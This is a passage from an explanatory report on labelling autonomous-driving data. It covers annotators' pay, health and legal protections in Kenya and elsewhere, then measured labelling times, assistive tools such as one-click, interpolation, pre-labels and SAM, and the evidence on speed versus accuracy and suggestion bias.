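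The evidence on health has the same problem. The Aapti Institute lists eye strain, back and wrist pain, chronic fatigue and anxiety, which could plausibly come from any job with long hours at a screen. It also describes trauma from violent material, which is mainly a risk for moderators. Of the 134 Kenyans whom Wilson and colleagues surveyed, 60 saw graphic content every day, but half of the sample moderates content. Someone who only draws boxes around cars probably sees much less of it.

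Labelling companies can assign the same person very different work. Kanyugi's labelling projects sometimes included nude images or pictures of dead people. Faith, a 26-year-old image annotator at Sama, made a more ordinary complaint to Fairwork: after a shift, it feels as if "your brain has been locked in a tiny container".

### Office contracts and freelance work

Workers at outsourcing firms generally have more security than freelancers on a platform. Sama, for example, gives workers on fixed-term contracts private health insurance and annual, sick and parental leave, though workers on casual contracts do not get the same benefits. But it matches the length of contracts to the projects, gives nobody a permanent contract even after several years, and pays no severance when it lets a contract run out.

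Between contracts, Sama's workers go on the "bench", where they wait without pay or benefits in case the company needs them again. Office staff therefore bear the cost of slack periods, much as freelancers on platforms do. Workers told Fairwork that fear of the bench made them work longer hours and stopped them from raising problems. Sama has promised to keep complaints separate from decisions about contract renewals, but Fairwork could not yet judge whether this works.

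When Kanyugi worked in CloudFactory's Nairobi office, regular employees received insurance, a pension, bonuses and maternity leave, while freelancers like him were paid only for the hours they worked. He earned about $180 a month and spent about $80 of it on travel, so working from home for Remotasks seemed much better, at least at first. For a time he did both jobs, working eight hours a day at each.

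Freelancers can lose their income without being dismissed, because a platform can stop showing them tasks. The labellers Schmidt interviewed worried about this constantly, though they were otherwise satisfied. Labellers who work in offices can ask a supervisor about a problem and find out whether their colleagues have it too.

### What labellers value

All five of Schmidt's interviewees said they enjoyed labelling. They liked the well-designed tools and the points and ranks that recorded their progress. Above all, they liked that the company paid every week and that its staff answered questions quickly and respectfully. Workers on Mechanical Turk, by contrast, worried about customers who paid late or not at all. The Venezuelans recruited and trained friends and relatives to help them through the economic crisis, even though they knew that more competition would probably lower their own pay.

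Income matters most where other jobs are scarce. In Mushro's survey, financial independence was the main reason for doing this work. Kanyugi had an economics degree but found no job in finance, and was selling clothes on the street before CloudFactory hired him. It is hard to say how typical his case is, because estimates of youth unemployment in Kenya vary widely. Fairwork cites a World Bank figure of 11.9% for people aged 15 to 24, while Wilson and colleagues cite 67% for those aged 15 to 34.

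How researchers found their subjects affects these answers. Spare5 recommended most of Schmidt's interviewees, so they were probably happier than average. Participants in the Kenyan studies came largely through unions and worker organisations, which are likely to attract people with complaints. None of the studies used a random sample of people who label driving data, and customers' secrecy makes such a sample difficult to obtain.

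### Which protections reach labellers abroad?

A German carmaker can buy labels from an American company that uses workers in Kenya to make them. A country's labour law mostly doesn't apply abroad, so these workers depend on Kenyan law, their own organisations, and whatever the companies in the supply chain agree to. According to AFP, Kenya has no law that specifically regulates data annotation.

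Kanyugi and nine other data workers formed a collective at the end of 2023. They wanted a trade union but found it difficult to set one up in Kenya, so they started the Data Labelers Association in early 2025. Within a few months it had 800 members, most of whom keep their membership secret because they fear the platforms will punish them. The association worked with the labour ministry and others to draw up a code of conduct for employers that includes fair pay, sick leave and maternity leave. AFP reported that the association was about to present the code to the major platforms.

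The code is voluntary. Its clearest result so far is that CloudFactory is willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses, according to Kanyugi. But Fairwork reported in 2025 that Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. Thirty-five workers had gone to court to challenge it.

Fairwork's ratings put pressure on companies through publicity, and they can cover labellers in any country if the company cooperates. They have led to some changes at Sama. In 2023, Sama first scored zero out of ten, then five after it made or promised 24 changes. In 2025 it scored three. The lower score does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork no longer gave points for promises and could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes. Sama made or promised another 22 changes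 during the second review, but it did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff.

Online platforms do worse, as only 4 of the 16 that Fairwork rated in 2025 got the point for paying at least the local minimum wage, *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) notes. The ratings cover many kinds of online work, and a company that pays the minimum may still not get the point if it doesn't provide enough evidence.

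Lawsuits over employment status have done little for labellers in poorer countries. The American class action against CrowdFlower ended in a settlement, so it set no precedent for other platforms. Even a ruling would not have helped a labeller in Caracas, because the US minimum wage applies only to work done in the United States. The Kenyan lawsuits against Sama and Meta concern content moderation, which Sama stopped doing in March 2023.

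If a platform directs and controls the work, the EU's Platform Work Directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). Workers can also demand that a person review important automated decisions. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. On 1 December, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the rules, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) points to Lithuania as the fourth.

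The directive covers online work only when people do it inside the EU. It could now help the Italian woman who labelled images for Spare5, but not her colleagues in Venezuela, even if all their images came from a German carmaker. The directive may give platforms another reason to send work abroad, where hourly pay was already far lower than in Europe.

On 12 June 2026, members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (EPLO, 2026). The treaty's subjects include pay, health and safety, social security and automated management (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). It protects freelancers as well as employees, and it explicitly includes online work (ILO, *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026*,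 2026).

One rule in the ILO's convention on platform workers could help answer labellers' long-standing question of why they see no tasks. According to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, when an automated system makes a significant decision about someone's job or pay, the platform must explain it in writing and involve a human appropriately. Governments argued hard over this rule, and it is not yet clear how national laws will apply it. Much will depend on whether they treat task allocation as a significant decision.

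The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and adopting the text did not commit any government to do so (Ius Laboris, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work*, 2026). Each country that ratifies it must protect the platform workers on its own territory (eTrade for all). A freelancer in Nairobi therefore needs Kenya to ratify it, wherever the customer is. A separate resolution encourages governments to cooperate when platforms operate across borders. People who work in the offices of outsourcing firms may not benefit, because the convention defines a platform as a company that organises work through automated decision-making. Sama's automatic targets might bring it under that definition, but that would depend on national law.

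## How long does labelling take, and what makes it faster?

A labeller needs a few seconds to draw a box around a car in an image, and more than an hour to outline everything in a street scene. Many figures still in use are old. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026) assumes 7 seconds for a box and 54 for an outline, both from a user study by Jain and Grauman. In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017), Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues point out that that study's instructions to labellers included a loosely fitting box as an example.

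The best-known segmentation times come from Cityscapes, a dataset of street images from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports that labellers finely outlined every object and surface in 5,000 images. For another 20,000, labellers drew rough polygons and had less than seven minutes per image.

*An Efficient Semi-Automated Scheme for Infrastructure LiDAR Annotation* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2023) cites the pedestrian dataset STCrowd, for which 20 professionals spent 960 person-hours making 219,000 cuboids, or about 16 seconds per cuboid. A thesis by Nefedov at the Technical University of Munich gives 70 seconds for a cuboid set entirely by hand. *Efficient video annotation with visual interpolation and frame selection guidance* (2020) gives the time for a tracked object, based on ten people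 drawing boxes around one object in each of 180 videos.

| Label | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Image box, dragged from corner to corner | 25.5 s, plus 9 s to check it | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Image box, four clicks | 7 s | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Cuboid, set by hand | 70 s | Nefedov |
| Cuboid, average of a large project | 16 s | Wu and colleagues |
| One object tracked through a video | 69–139 s, depending on the tool | *Efficient video annotation with visual interpolation and frame selection guidance* |
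| Street image, coarse segmentation | Under 7 min | Cordts and colleagues |
| Street image, fine segmentation | Over 90 min, with quality control | Cordts and colleagues |

### What slows a labeller down

Fine labels in Cityscapes take about 13 times as much work as coarse ones. They raise coverage from 67.5% to 97.1% of the pixels, and much of the added area is along the edges of objects. The ratio is a little too high, because only the fine figure includes quality control. But *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022) gives similar times for another driving dataset, 75 minutes for a fine label and 7 for a coarse one, based on ten images of each kind.

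Images with more classes also take longer to label. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) cites averages of 10 minutes per image for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 60 minutes for CamVid, a driving dataset with many classes per image.

A cuboid takes longer to draw than a rectangle because the labeller has more to set and can't see all of it from one angle. Turning the point cloud to a useful angle takes time, and *Viewpoint Recommendation for Point Cloud Labeling through Interaction Cost Modeling* (2026) describes software that suggests one.

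Objects with few points take even longer to label. Wu and colleagues timed people labelling a crowded 200-frame lidar recording of a road junction in Florida. With an existing tool, trained labellers took 80.5 minutes on average for the cars and 119.5 for the pedestrians, although the dataset as a whole has nearly twice as many vehicles as pedestrians. Untrained labellers took 152 and 185 minutes. Pedestrians return few points and often walk in groups, where they hide one another. The points seldom show which way someone is facing, so the labeller has to look at earlier and later frames.

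*Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) reports that scenes with more objects take more work to label, but less time per object. This is probably because labellers only have to familiarise themselves with each scene once. Each attribute, however, adds another decision. In *ToosiCubix* (2025), a method for making cuboids from camera images alone, labellers spent about 70 seconds on each vehicle, mostly on the similar work of choosing visible parts and naming them, for example "Wheel-Rear-Left".

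### Four clicks instead of a dragged box

To draw a box in the traditional way, a labeller clicks where one corner should be, drags the mouse to the opposite corner, and adjusts the sides until they fit. The corners usually lie outside the object, so the labeller has to guess where to click first.

Papadopoulos and colleagues asked crowdworkers to click on an object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points instead of drawing a box around it. These four points determine the box, so nobody has to adjust it. Each box took 7 seconds on average, compared with 34.5 seconds for the traditional method in an earlier study, and the boxes were about equally accurate.

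That is a fivefold gain, but the 34.5 seconds include 9 seconds for checking the finished box, a step the new method did not have. For drawing alone, the gain is about 3.6 times (25.5 / 7). Instead of checking each box, the new method relied on an entrance test and on one image with a known answer in every batch of ten. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) shows that the speed held up at scale, with an average of 7.4 seconds per box and 90% of the boxes made this way.

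The first click took about 2.5 seconds and each later one about 1.5, so finding the object took roughly one second. But the crowdworkers knew which class of object to look for and marked only one per image. Finding every road user in a busy street takes much longer.

### One click in a point cloud

*LATTE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) combines three aids in a free lidar labelling tool. In the first, a model segments the camera image and the tool transfers the result to the matching lidar points, so that likely cars and pedestrians stand out.

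The second needs one click on an object. The software removes the ground points, then collects the neighbours of the clicked point, their neighbours, and so on until it reaches a gap. It fits a rectangle around this cluster as seen from above, and the labeller can adjust the rectangle.

The third aid is tracking. A Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating motion) predicts an object's position in the next frame from its earlier positions. The labeller corrects the prediction if necessary, and the filter uses the corrected position for its next estimate.

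| Aids available | Seconds per object | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.51 | – |
| Camera | 3.88 | 2.5× |
| One click | 2.55 | 3.7× |
| Tracking | 2.41 | 3.9× |
| All three | 1.53 | 6.2× |

The three gains don't multiply to a 36-fold speedup, which would mean a quarter of a second per object, because the aids partly save the same work. A labeller who gets a good box from tracking doesn't need one-click fitting in that frame, and still has to look at the result.

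The test was also fairly easy. Nine volunteers labelled sequences of only five frames, drew rectangles without a height, and skipped distant or heavily hidden objects. Nefedov reports that one-click methods cut the average time for complete cuboids from 70 seconds to 20.

### Labelling key frames and filling the gaps

With interpolation, the labeller only has to place boxes in certain frames, called key frames. If a car is at 0 metres in frame 1 and at 10 metres in frame 11, linear interpolation puts it at 3 metres in frame 4. Correcting a box in between creates a new key frame and changes the boxes on either side.

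*Heuristics2Annotate* (2021) describes labelling marathon videos with a method that was almost three times faster than drawing every box, even including the time for corrections. Videos from a shaky camera needed more corrections because the runners did not move in straight lines across the image.

A tracker that follows the object's appearance between key frames can handle such movements better than linear interpolation. In *Efficient video annotation with visual interpolation and frame selection guidance*, it cut the total time from 6.96 hours to 3.45 at about the same quality. Using every 40th frame as a key frame was faster than letting labellers choose the key frames themselves, or gave better boxes in the same time.

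Wu and colleagues used a similar approach in lidar. One model detects and tracks all the objects it can, and a second tracks any object the labeller adds. Every tenth frame is a key frame. Trained labellers finished the Florida sequence in 52 minutes, compared with 200 minutes using the existing tool. That tool could already carry boxes forward, so the nearly fourfold gain is in addition to the time saved by simpler tracking.

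When frames share a 3D scene, objects that don't move need only one label. *KITTI-360* (2021) describes people labelling about 240 frames at once this way, which took about three hours, or 45 seconds per frame.

Labelling speeds are hard to judge without knowing the quality of the labels. In *3D BAT* (2019), users labelled 300 lidar scans in about an hour with interpolation, but their cuboids had an average IoU of only 0.14 with the reference. Production work can also be much slower than a demonstration. Professional labellers took about 70 hours for each of the 20 driving videos in *EMT* (2025), even though their tool carried boxes from frame to frame. They labelled about 570,000 boxes in total, which works out to about 9 seconds per box.

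### Correcting a model's labels

Before the labeller opens a recording, a model pre-labels it by proposing a class and a box for each object it finds. The labeller accepts, adjusts or deletes each proposal, then looks for objects that the model missed.

Whether this saves time depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to check a proposal, 8 to correct a bad one and 7 to draw a box from scratch. If a share q of the proposals needs correcting, pre-labels save time when

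2 + 8q < 7

so they help if fewer than about 63% need work. With a weaker model, labellers would do better to start from nothing.

The largest reported gain comes from *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models* (2018), where people helped by a detector took 3.7 seconds per cuboid on KITTI, compared with about 114 seconds for an earlier published method. The two methods used different people and tools, so pre-labels don't explain all of the difference.

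Direct comparisons have found smaller savings, though on other kinds of video. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that pre-labels cut the average time by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146, and that 72% of labellers were faster with them. *GAZE* (2025) reports savings of 28% to 32% on recordings of up to eight hours.

The best recent measurement of labelling time on driving images is in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 120 people corrected a detector's boxes on KITTI images. They took 26.7 seconds per image, or about 4.5 seconds per box, with about six boxes in each image. Nobody labelled from scratch, so the study doesn't measure how much time the detector's boxes saved.

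It does measure the effect of showing people where to look. Half the participants saw each edge of a box coloured from blue to red according to the detector's uncertainty about that edge's position. They took 24.8 seconds, 7% less than participants who didn't see the colours. The overall difference is barely significant by one test and not significant by a stricter one, but it is clearer on harder images. Without the colours, participants spent more effort on boxes that were already accurate.

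Pre-labels can make labelling faster but leave it incomplete, because labellers still have to search for the missing objects. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Improving the Identification of Cars for Autonomous Driving*, Gamboa, Libreros and colleagues gave 14 crowdworkers driving images in which a detector had found 55% of the cars. The crowdworkers found 45% of the rest, which left about a quarter of all the cars without a box.

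### What foundation models have changed

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and use for many tasks. The most influential one for image labelling has been Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023. A labeller clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and SAM returns the object's outline.

Using a model to help with labelling saves the most time where people used to trace outlines by hand. *The Common Objects Underwater (COU) Dataset for Robust Underwater Object Detection* (2025) reports that drawing an outline by hand takes over 2 minutes, while drawing a box takes 12 to 15 seconds. The team drew only the boxes and let SAM make the outlines, which took about half a second of computing per image. In *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), an adapted version of SAM cut by 60% the time an expert needed to outline avalanches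 in satellite radar images.

SAM 2, the successor to SAM, carries an outline from one video frame to the next. According to *SAM 2* (2024), labellers took 37.8 seconds per frame when they used the original SAM on each frame separately. An early version of SAM 2 that passed outlines on to later frames reduced this to 7.4 seconds, and the full model, which also accepts corrective clicks, reduced it to 4.5. Labellers can also skip most frames if a model fills them in. In *SAM 2++* (2025), they labelled every frame at first, then every 10th and finally every 20th as the model improved.

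Similar tools now exist for lidar. *SALT* (2025) describes one that converts a sequence of point clouds into a kind of video. SAM 2 segments the video, and a labeller then corrects the result. The tool's score for segmenting and tracking objects was about half that of models trained on hand-made lidar labels, so labellers would still have to fix many object IDs.

*Bootstrapping a 4D LiDAR Annotation Tool from Video Foundation Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained to follow an object through the point clouds after a single click. In testing, a whole scene needed about ten initial clicks per frame, but the clicks were simulated and nobody was timed. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured 1.5 to 2.5 seconds per click on photographs. At that speed, ten clicks would take 15 to 25 seconds, not counting the time to check the result.

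### A 200-frame sequence, worked through

A lidar sequence of 200 frames with 20 objects, all visible throughout, needs 200 × 20 = 4,000 cuboids. At ten frames a second, the sequence covers 20 seconds of driving.

Labelling every tenth frame, plus the last one, gives 21 key frames and 420 cuboids to place by hand. Software fills in the other 3,580. The calculation assumes 10% of these need correcting. The figure of 15 seconds per cuboid is close to the STCrowd average, and the other times are rough guesses.

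| Step | Assumed time | Frame by frame | Every tenth frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the objects and assign IDs | 60 s per object | 0.33 h | 0.33 h |
| Place cuboids | 15 s each | 16.67 h | 1.75 h |
| Correct interpolated cuboids | 8 s each | – | 0.80 h |
| Check every frame | 15 s per frame | 0.83 h | 0.83 h |
| Total | | 17.8 h | 3.7 h |

The labeller places 9.5 times fewer cuboids, but the whole job is only 4.8 times faster. If 30% of the interpolated cuboids need correcting, perhaps because many cars are turning, the total rises from 3.7 to 5.3 hours and the job is only 3.4 times faster. The 3.7-hour estimate is close to the 3.3 hours that trained labellers needed for the Florida sequence with the existing tool, but that was a different sequence and the time did not include a separate review.

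### Why faster drawing saves less than it seems

If a one-click tool cut the time per cuboid from 15 seconds to 5, labelling frame by frame would take 6.7 hours instead of 17.8. Labelling with key frames would only fall from 3.7 hours to 2.5, because placing cuboids takes less than half of the time in that method. Even if the tool placed them instantly, about two hours of searching, correcting and checking would remain.

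The general rule is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If an aid triples the speed of steps that take up 47% of labelling time, the whole job becomes 1.46 times as fast, because the other 53% of the work takes as long as before. Each new aid therefore tends to save less than the one before, unless it speeds up a different part of the work.

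Drawing boxes faster speeds up the whole labelling task by a smaller factor, because the other steps take as long as before. *The Open Images Dataset V4* cites older measurements in which labelling one box took 25.5 seconds of drawing, 9.0 of checking and 7.8 of looking for further objects. Replacing only the drawing with 7.4 seconds of clicking reduces the total from 42.3 seconds to 24.2, which makes this step 3.4 times faster but the whole task only 1.7 times faster.

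The effect is even stronger in *SAM 3* (2025), which describes Meta's next version of the model. Labellers received an image and the name of a food or drink, and had to outline everything that matched. In most cases nothing did, so they spent most of their time looking. Starting with the model's outlines cut the average time only from 90 seconds to 86. Splitting the work into separate checking and correction tasks cut it to 50 seconds, and having AI models do the checking reduced the human time to 23 seconds.

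In video, labellers who started from the model's outlines took 40% longer than those who started from nothing. They had more candidates to check and correct, but they also labelled 9% more objects.

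## Does faster labelling produce worse labels?

Labellers make more mistakes when they hurry, but better tools or practice can make them faster without making them less accurate. A graph of error rate against time per item, which Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015) call an error-time curve, shows the difference. The curve usually falls steeply at first and then flattens. Someone who hurries moves left along it, where the error rate is higher. A better tool or better training shifts the whole curve, so people make fewer errors in the same time.

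Having labellers click on an object's four outermost points cut the time per box to a fifth at about the same accuracy. Training and selecting labellers can also improve the trade-off between speed and accuracy. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a qualification test for crowdworkers, the average IoU between their boxes and the reference boxes rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.7 rose from 68% to 91%. Some of this gain probably came from turning careless people away. According to *The Open Images Dataset V4*, Google's labellers drew 800 practice boxes and had to achieve an IoU above 0.84 in at most 20 seconds per box to qualify.

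Other tools save time but make labels slightly less accurate. In *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019), labellers named each object aloud while they drew its box. This took 6.5 seconds per object and was 1.9 times as fast as the standard two-step method. The boxes fitted almost as well, but the share of wrong classes rose from 3.6% to 5.8%, an increase of about 60%.

*Rapid Object Annotation* (2024) measures speed and quality together as the number of good boxes per second. On video, its tool produced about 0.75 boxes a second with an IoU of at least 0.7, compared with 0.14 for the four-click method. But a faster tool can score higher on this measure even if it makes errors more often. For example, a tool that produces 20 boxes a minute, 14 of them good, scores higher than one that produces 10, 9 of them good. The faster tool's error rate is 30%, compared with 10%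 for the slower one.

### A tenth of a second per image

*Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that deliberately made people work too fast to avoid mistakes. Workers saw ten images a second and pressed the space bar whenever they saw, for example, a dog. In a preliminary test, people took 0.38 seconds on average to react. Several more images had gone by in that time, so a single key press did not identify the image they had reacted to.

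The team showed each worker the images in a different random order so that it could recover the answers. Software spread each key press over the images shown about 0.4 seconds earlier, using a normal distribution, and added up the probabilities from all the workers. An image of a dog scored highly with most workers, while the images shown just before and after it changed from one worker to the next.

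| Pace | Workers per image | Total time per image | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 3 | 5.1 s | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 s per image | 5 | 0.5 s | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 s per image | 10 | 1.0 s | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With five workers, the method was ten times faster than the original and just as precise, but it missed 19% of the target images instead of 4%. Using ten workers eliminated that gap and still took only a fifth of the original time.

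This method is poorly suited to driving data. People could react only about once every 0.4 seconds, so recall fell when more than 35% of the images contained the target, and most street images contain a car. Krishna and colleagues could also accept missed images because there were always more to label, whereas a pedestrian whom everyone misses stays in the dataset as an error. Confirming that an image doesn't contain the target is also slow. When workers had to press the key for images without a dog, they caught only 31% of them at ten images a second. They had to slow down to two images a second to catch 90%.

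Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, tested less extreme limits. They asked 30 people to identify dog breeds in 250 photographs, which disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. With two very similar terriers counted as one breed, accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at 1 second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds. The team suggests that boredom may explain the drop at 2.5 seconds, since people had to wait for the photograph to disappear. The drop could also be due to chance, because each group had only ten people.

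Shorter time limits reduced accuracy most for small subjects. When the dog was small in the frame, accuracy was 95% at 1 second but only 69% at 0.1 seconds. A uniform time limit could therefore do the most harm to labels for distant cars and pedestrians, which are common in driving data. When the team required a two-thirds majority among three people, the remaining labels from the fastest group were 99.6% correct, but only 161 of the 250 photographs had one, compared with 212 at 1 second.

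Comparable experiments on boxes and cuboids are hard to find. Lim and colleagues left segmentation to future work, partly because people can't outline an object after it has disappeared. Penquitt and colleagues set time limits when they relabelled street scenes and photographs, but the limits were equivalent to 90 seconds per box. People took 6 to 12 seconds on average, so the limits probably hurried very few of them.

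### Are slow labellers more accurate?

Among people who choose their own pace, the slower ones are only slightly more accurate. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), crowdworkers answered yes-or-no questions about short videos. The correlation between the time a worker took and their recall was 0.227, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation in recall (0.227²). The correlation between time and precision was close to zero.

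People can even be slower when they are wrong. Lim and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which over 2,500 people classified small images without a time limit. About 95% of them took longer on average over their wrong answers than over their right ones, presumably because difficult images cause both delays and mistakes. Timings from ordinary work are therefore poor evidence of how hurrying affects accuracy, and measuring that effect requires an experiment that controls how fast people work.

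Labellers can also get faster with practice without agreeing less often. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their median time fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and during the largest speed-up they agreed with each other as often as before. Agreement dropped sharply later, when their speed had already levelled off, so monitoring speed alone would have missed the decline. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, though, and findings about reading tweets may not apply to drawing boxes.

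### Paying for speed and paying for accuracy

A labeller paid per item earns more by hurrying, unless mistakes reduce their pay enough. Suppose a careful labeller takes 10 seconds per item and gets 2% wrong, while a hurried one takes 8 seconds and gets 5% wrong. Assuming errors are independent, the table shows how many items per hour a platform would pay each labeller for under different rules.

| Rule | Careful | Hurried |
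|---|---|---|
| No pay for a wrong item | 353 | 428 |
| No pay for a batch of ten with any error | 294 | 269 |
| The same, but reviewers catch only half of the errors | 326 | 349 |

Rejecting whole batches makes care worthwhile in this example, but only if reviewers catch most of the errors.

Paying more may not improve quality. In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which better-paid people did more work, but its quality was no better. The better-paid people also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. However, a quota, which pays for a set amount of work, produced better results for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

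Financial penalties have improved accuracy in some tests. Horton, Chen and Shaw compared social and financial incentives in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. According to the summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers without a special incentive gave 2.08 correct answers on average. Docking workers' pay for disagreeing with others added almost half a correct answer, as did tying their pay to predicting how others would answer. Social incentives had no measurable effect.

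In randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not others (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*).

None of these experiments tested boxes or cuboids on driving data, and a penalty for disagreement could do harm there. A labeller who thinks a distant shape is a cyclist, but expects everyone else to say "pedestrian", would earn more by also saying "pedestrian", and the customer would never find out that the object was unclear.

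### Do poor working conditions affect accuracy?

The evidence for a link between working conditions and label accuracy comes mainly from interviews and surveys. The studies described earlier did not measure the accuracy of driving labels, so they cannot show how much pay, fatigue or staff turnover affects it. In the survey of American data workers by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, more than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been trained enough to do. Workers are well placed to notice such problems, but their answers are not enough to estimate how many labels are wrong as a result.

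*Much Ado About Time* provides some indirect evidence on turnover. Its crowdworkers got better as they became familiar with the task, and a company that keeps replacing its labellers loses that experience. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy held steady over 250 photographs, but their whole study was meant to take less than 45 minutes, so it is weak evidence about fatigue at the end of an eight-hour shift.

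### How a suggestion changes the answer

Labellers can accept a suggested label with one click, but to reject it they have to decide what the right label is. If most suggestions are correct, people can get used to accepting them. Penquitt and colleagues measured this on class labels. Their labellers saw an object with a box drawn around it and a proposed class, such as "cup", which they could confirm or change. The person who first marked the object had proposed the class, not a model.

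For comparison, 11 other people labelled 1,000 objects from each dataset without seeing a proposed class. For COCO, they labelled 1,000 from each group of classes. The table gives the average share of people who chose the proposed class.

| Objects | Without a proposal | With a proposal | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 |
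| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
| COCO, vehicles | 81.0% | 84.2% | +3.2 |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |

The effect is large for kitchen objects, where it can be hard to tell a cup from a bowl, and absent in KITTI. The proposal may not account for the whole difference, because the second group consisted of different people, who saw objects of all classes in mixed order instead of one class at a time. Some of the proposals that people accepted were right, so not every additional "yes" is an error. Working without proposals took about twice as long, which makes it expensive for a large dataset.

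Penquitt and colleagues therefore kept the proposals and corrected the results statistically. For kitchen objects, they multiplied the share of the proposed class by 0.3 and rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. If 10 of 11 people had accepted "cup", its share fell from 91% to 75%. The correction reduced the average bias from 16.8 points to 7.2. It cannot change a unanimous answer, because no other class can receive the remaining share.

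When people review a model's pre-labels, the accuracy of the final labels depends on how often the model is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewers miss. Suppose labellers working from scratch get 4% of the classes wrong, and reviewers miss 30% of the model's class errors. If the reviewers add no errors of their own, the reviewed pre-labels are more accurate as long as the model gets less than about 13% of the classes wrong (4 / 0.3). The remaining errors may be harder to deal with, though, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake on similar objects.

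Pre-labels can speed up work without lowering quality. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), people who marked the grammatical structure of sentences worked faster with a program's suggestions and were about as accurate as without them. They also agreed with each other more often, but this is weak evidence of quality when everyone starts from the same suggestions.

The crowdworkers in the driving test described earlier often missed the same objects that the model had missed. Software can tighten loose boxes afterwards, as *DeepBbox* (2019) demonstrates on KITTI, but tightening does not add boxes for missed objects.

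### Many rough labels or fewer careful ones?

A team with a fixed number of hours can label more images roughly or fewer images carefully. In *Narrowing the Gap*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) had people relabel 12,000 COCO photographs. The only rule for the boxes was that someone else had to be able to tell which object each box was for.

On the same 12,000 images, the rough boxes lowered the AP of two detectors by 1.5 and 1.6 points out of 100. The detectors mostly got worse at positioning objects precisely. They lost less than a point when a match needed an IoU of only 0.5, but about 2.5 points when it needed 0.75.

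Additional images can make up for this. Suppose careful boxes take half as long again as rough ones, so that the same hours would pay for only 8,000 carefully labelled images. With careful labels, one of the detectors scored 22.8 on 12,000 images and 38.5 on the full set of about 118,000. That is 15.7 points for 3.3 doublings of the data, or about 4.8 points per doubling. Going from 8,000 images to 12,000 is 0.58 of a doubling, so it should add

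0.58 × 4.8 = 2.8 points

After subtracting the 1.6 points lost to rough boxes, the larger set would still have an advantage of about 1.2 points. But each doubling tends to help less as a dataset grows. If the loss from rough boxes stays the same, careful boxes give better results once a doubling adds less than about 2.7 points. Wang and colleagues consider pixel-accurate boxes crucial for real-world uses.

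The experiment tested only loose boxes. The labellers received hints from the original COCO labels so that they would miss about the same objects and make about the same class errors. Labellers in a real hurry would probably miss more objects. This matters because Agnew and colleagues found in *Annotation Quality Versus Quantity for Object Detection and Instance Segmentation* (2024) that loose boxes do the least harm of the errors they tested. They trained three models on subsets of different sizes from COCO and ADE20K, another image collection, with artificial errors added to the labels. Wrong classes lowered the scores most, followed by missing objects and then inaccurate positions. Adding images with worse labels still helped, but how much depended on how bad the labels were. A team that needs to save time should therefore accept looser boxes before it cuts the time for finding and identifying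 objects.

Larger numbers of labels compensate for random errors, but not for shared ones. If each label is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and all labels share an offset b, the average of n labels is off by about

√(b² + σ²/n)

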